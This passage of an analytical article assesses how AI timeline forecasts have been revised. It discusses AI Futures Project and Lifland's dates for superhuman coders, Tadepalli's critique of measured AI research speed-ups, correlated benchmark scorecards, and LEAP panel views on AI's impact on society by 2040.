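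By the same standard, the November revision reverses his verdict. If SAR arrives by the end of 2027, a superhuman coder will almost certainly exist by then too. The model's date would then be at least a year too late, and Lifland's adjusted date of 2030, taken as the middle of the year, would be at least two and a half years too late. His adjustment will have made the forecast more accurate only if the superhuman coder arrives after about September 2029.

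The December 2025 model gave a later date for coding automation, and AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before then. The group now thinks it underestimated that speedup.

The November forecast could be an overreaction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but changed his mind about what they imply. He argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computation for experiments as AI made them more productive, so less of the speedup is due to AI labour. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computation speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 without more help from AI.

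He also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of them than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of 1.3 times and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times, well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses. He accepts that the true figure is higher, because GPT-5.2 is already a useful research assistant and the answer leaves out whatever help it gave.

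If he is right, the August forecasts may turn out better than the November ones, and Lifland's longer timelines may have been an improvement after all. His objection to an early date for TED-AI is stronger, because METR studied AI research at one company. Its report contains no evidence about whether an AI that is superhuman at research would soon learn law, management or accounting.

Erdil's new median of 2040 matches the date Besiroglu got by taking five years off 2045. Besiroglu's adjustment now looks good in the same limited way that Lifland's did in August, because another forecast has moved towards it. But Erdil seems to have moved because of events in the following 19 months, so the match may be a coincidence.

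### From test scores to jobs

A good record on benchmarks shows that a forecaster understands how quickly AI companies improve at tasks they can measure. Remote work also includes tasks that nobody can score automatically, and forecasters have had far less practice forecasting those. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted most benchmark scores well but did badly on revenue and public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which it did.

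The scorecards also track some of the same measures. FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and Todd's review. METR's time horizons appear in the LEAP survey, Todd's review, Cotra's forecast and the grading of *AI 2027*, and three of the scorecards include AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI also finds that scores on the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together. One surprise, such as the faster progress since 2024, can therefore make forecasters look too cautious on a dozen questions at once, and a slowdown could make the same forecasters look too optimistic on all of them.

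Forecasters who publish their revisions are not typical. FutureSearch included only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with ranges, and its author chose them partly because he thinks they have the best records. People who follow AI closely enough to publish regular updates may also react more strongly to each new model.

The LEAP panel gives a less selective picture, because the Forecasting Research Institute asks panelists the same question again whether or not they have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the 264 stayed within one level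 of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Over the same nine months, Lifland's median for AC moved later, then moved about a year and a half earlier.
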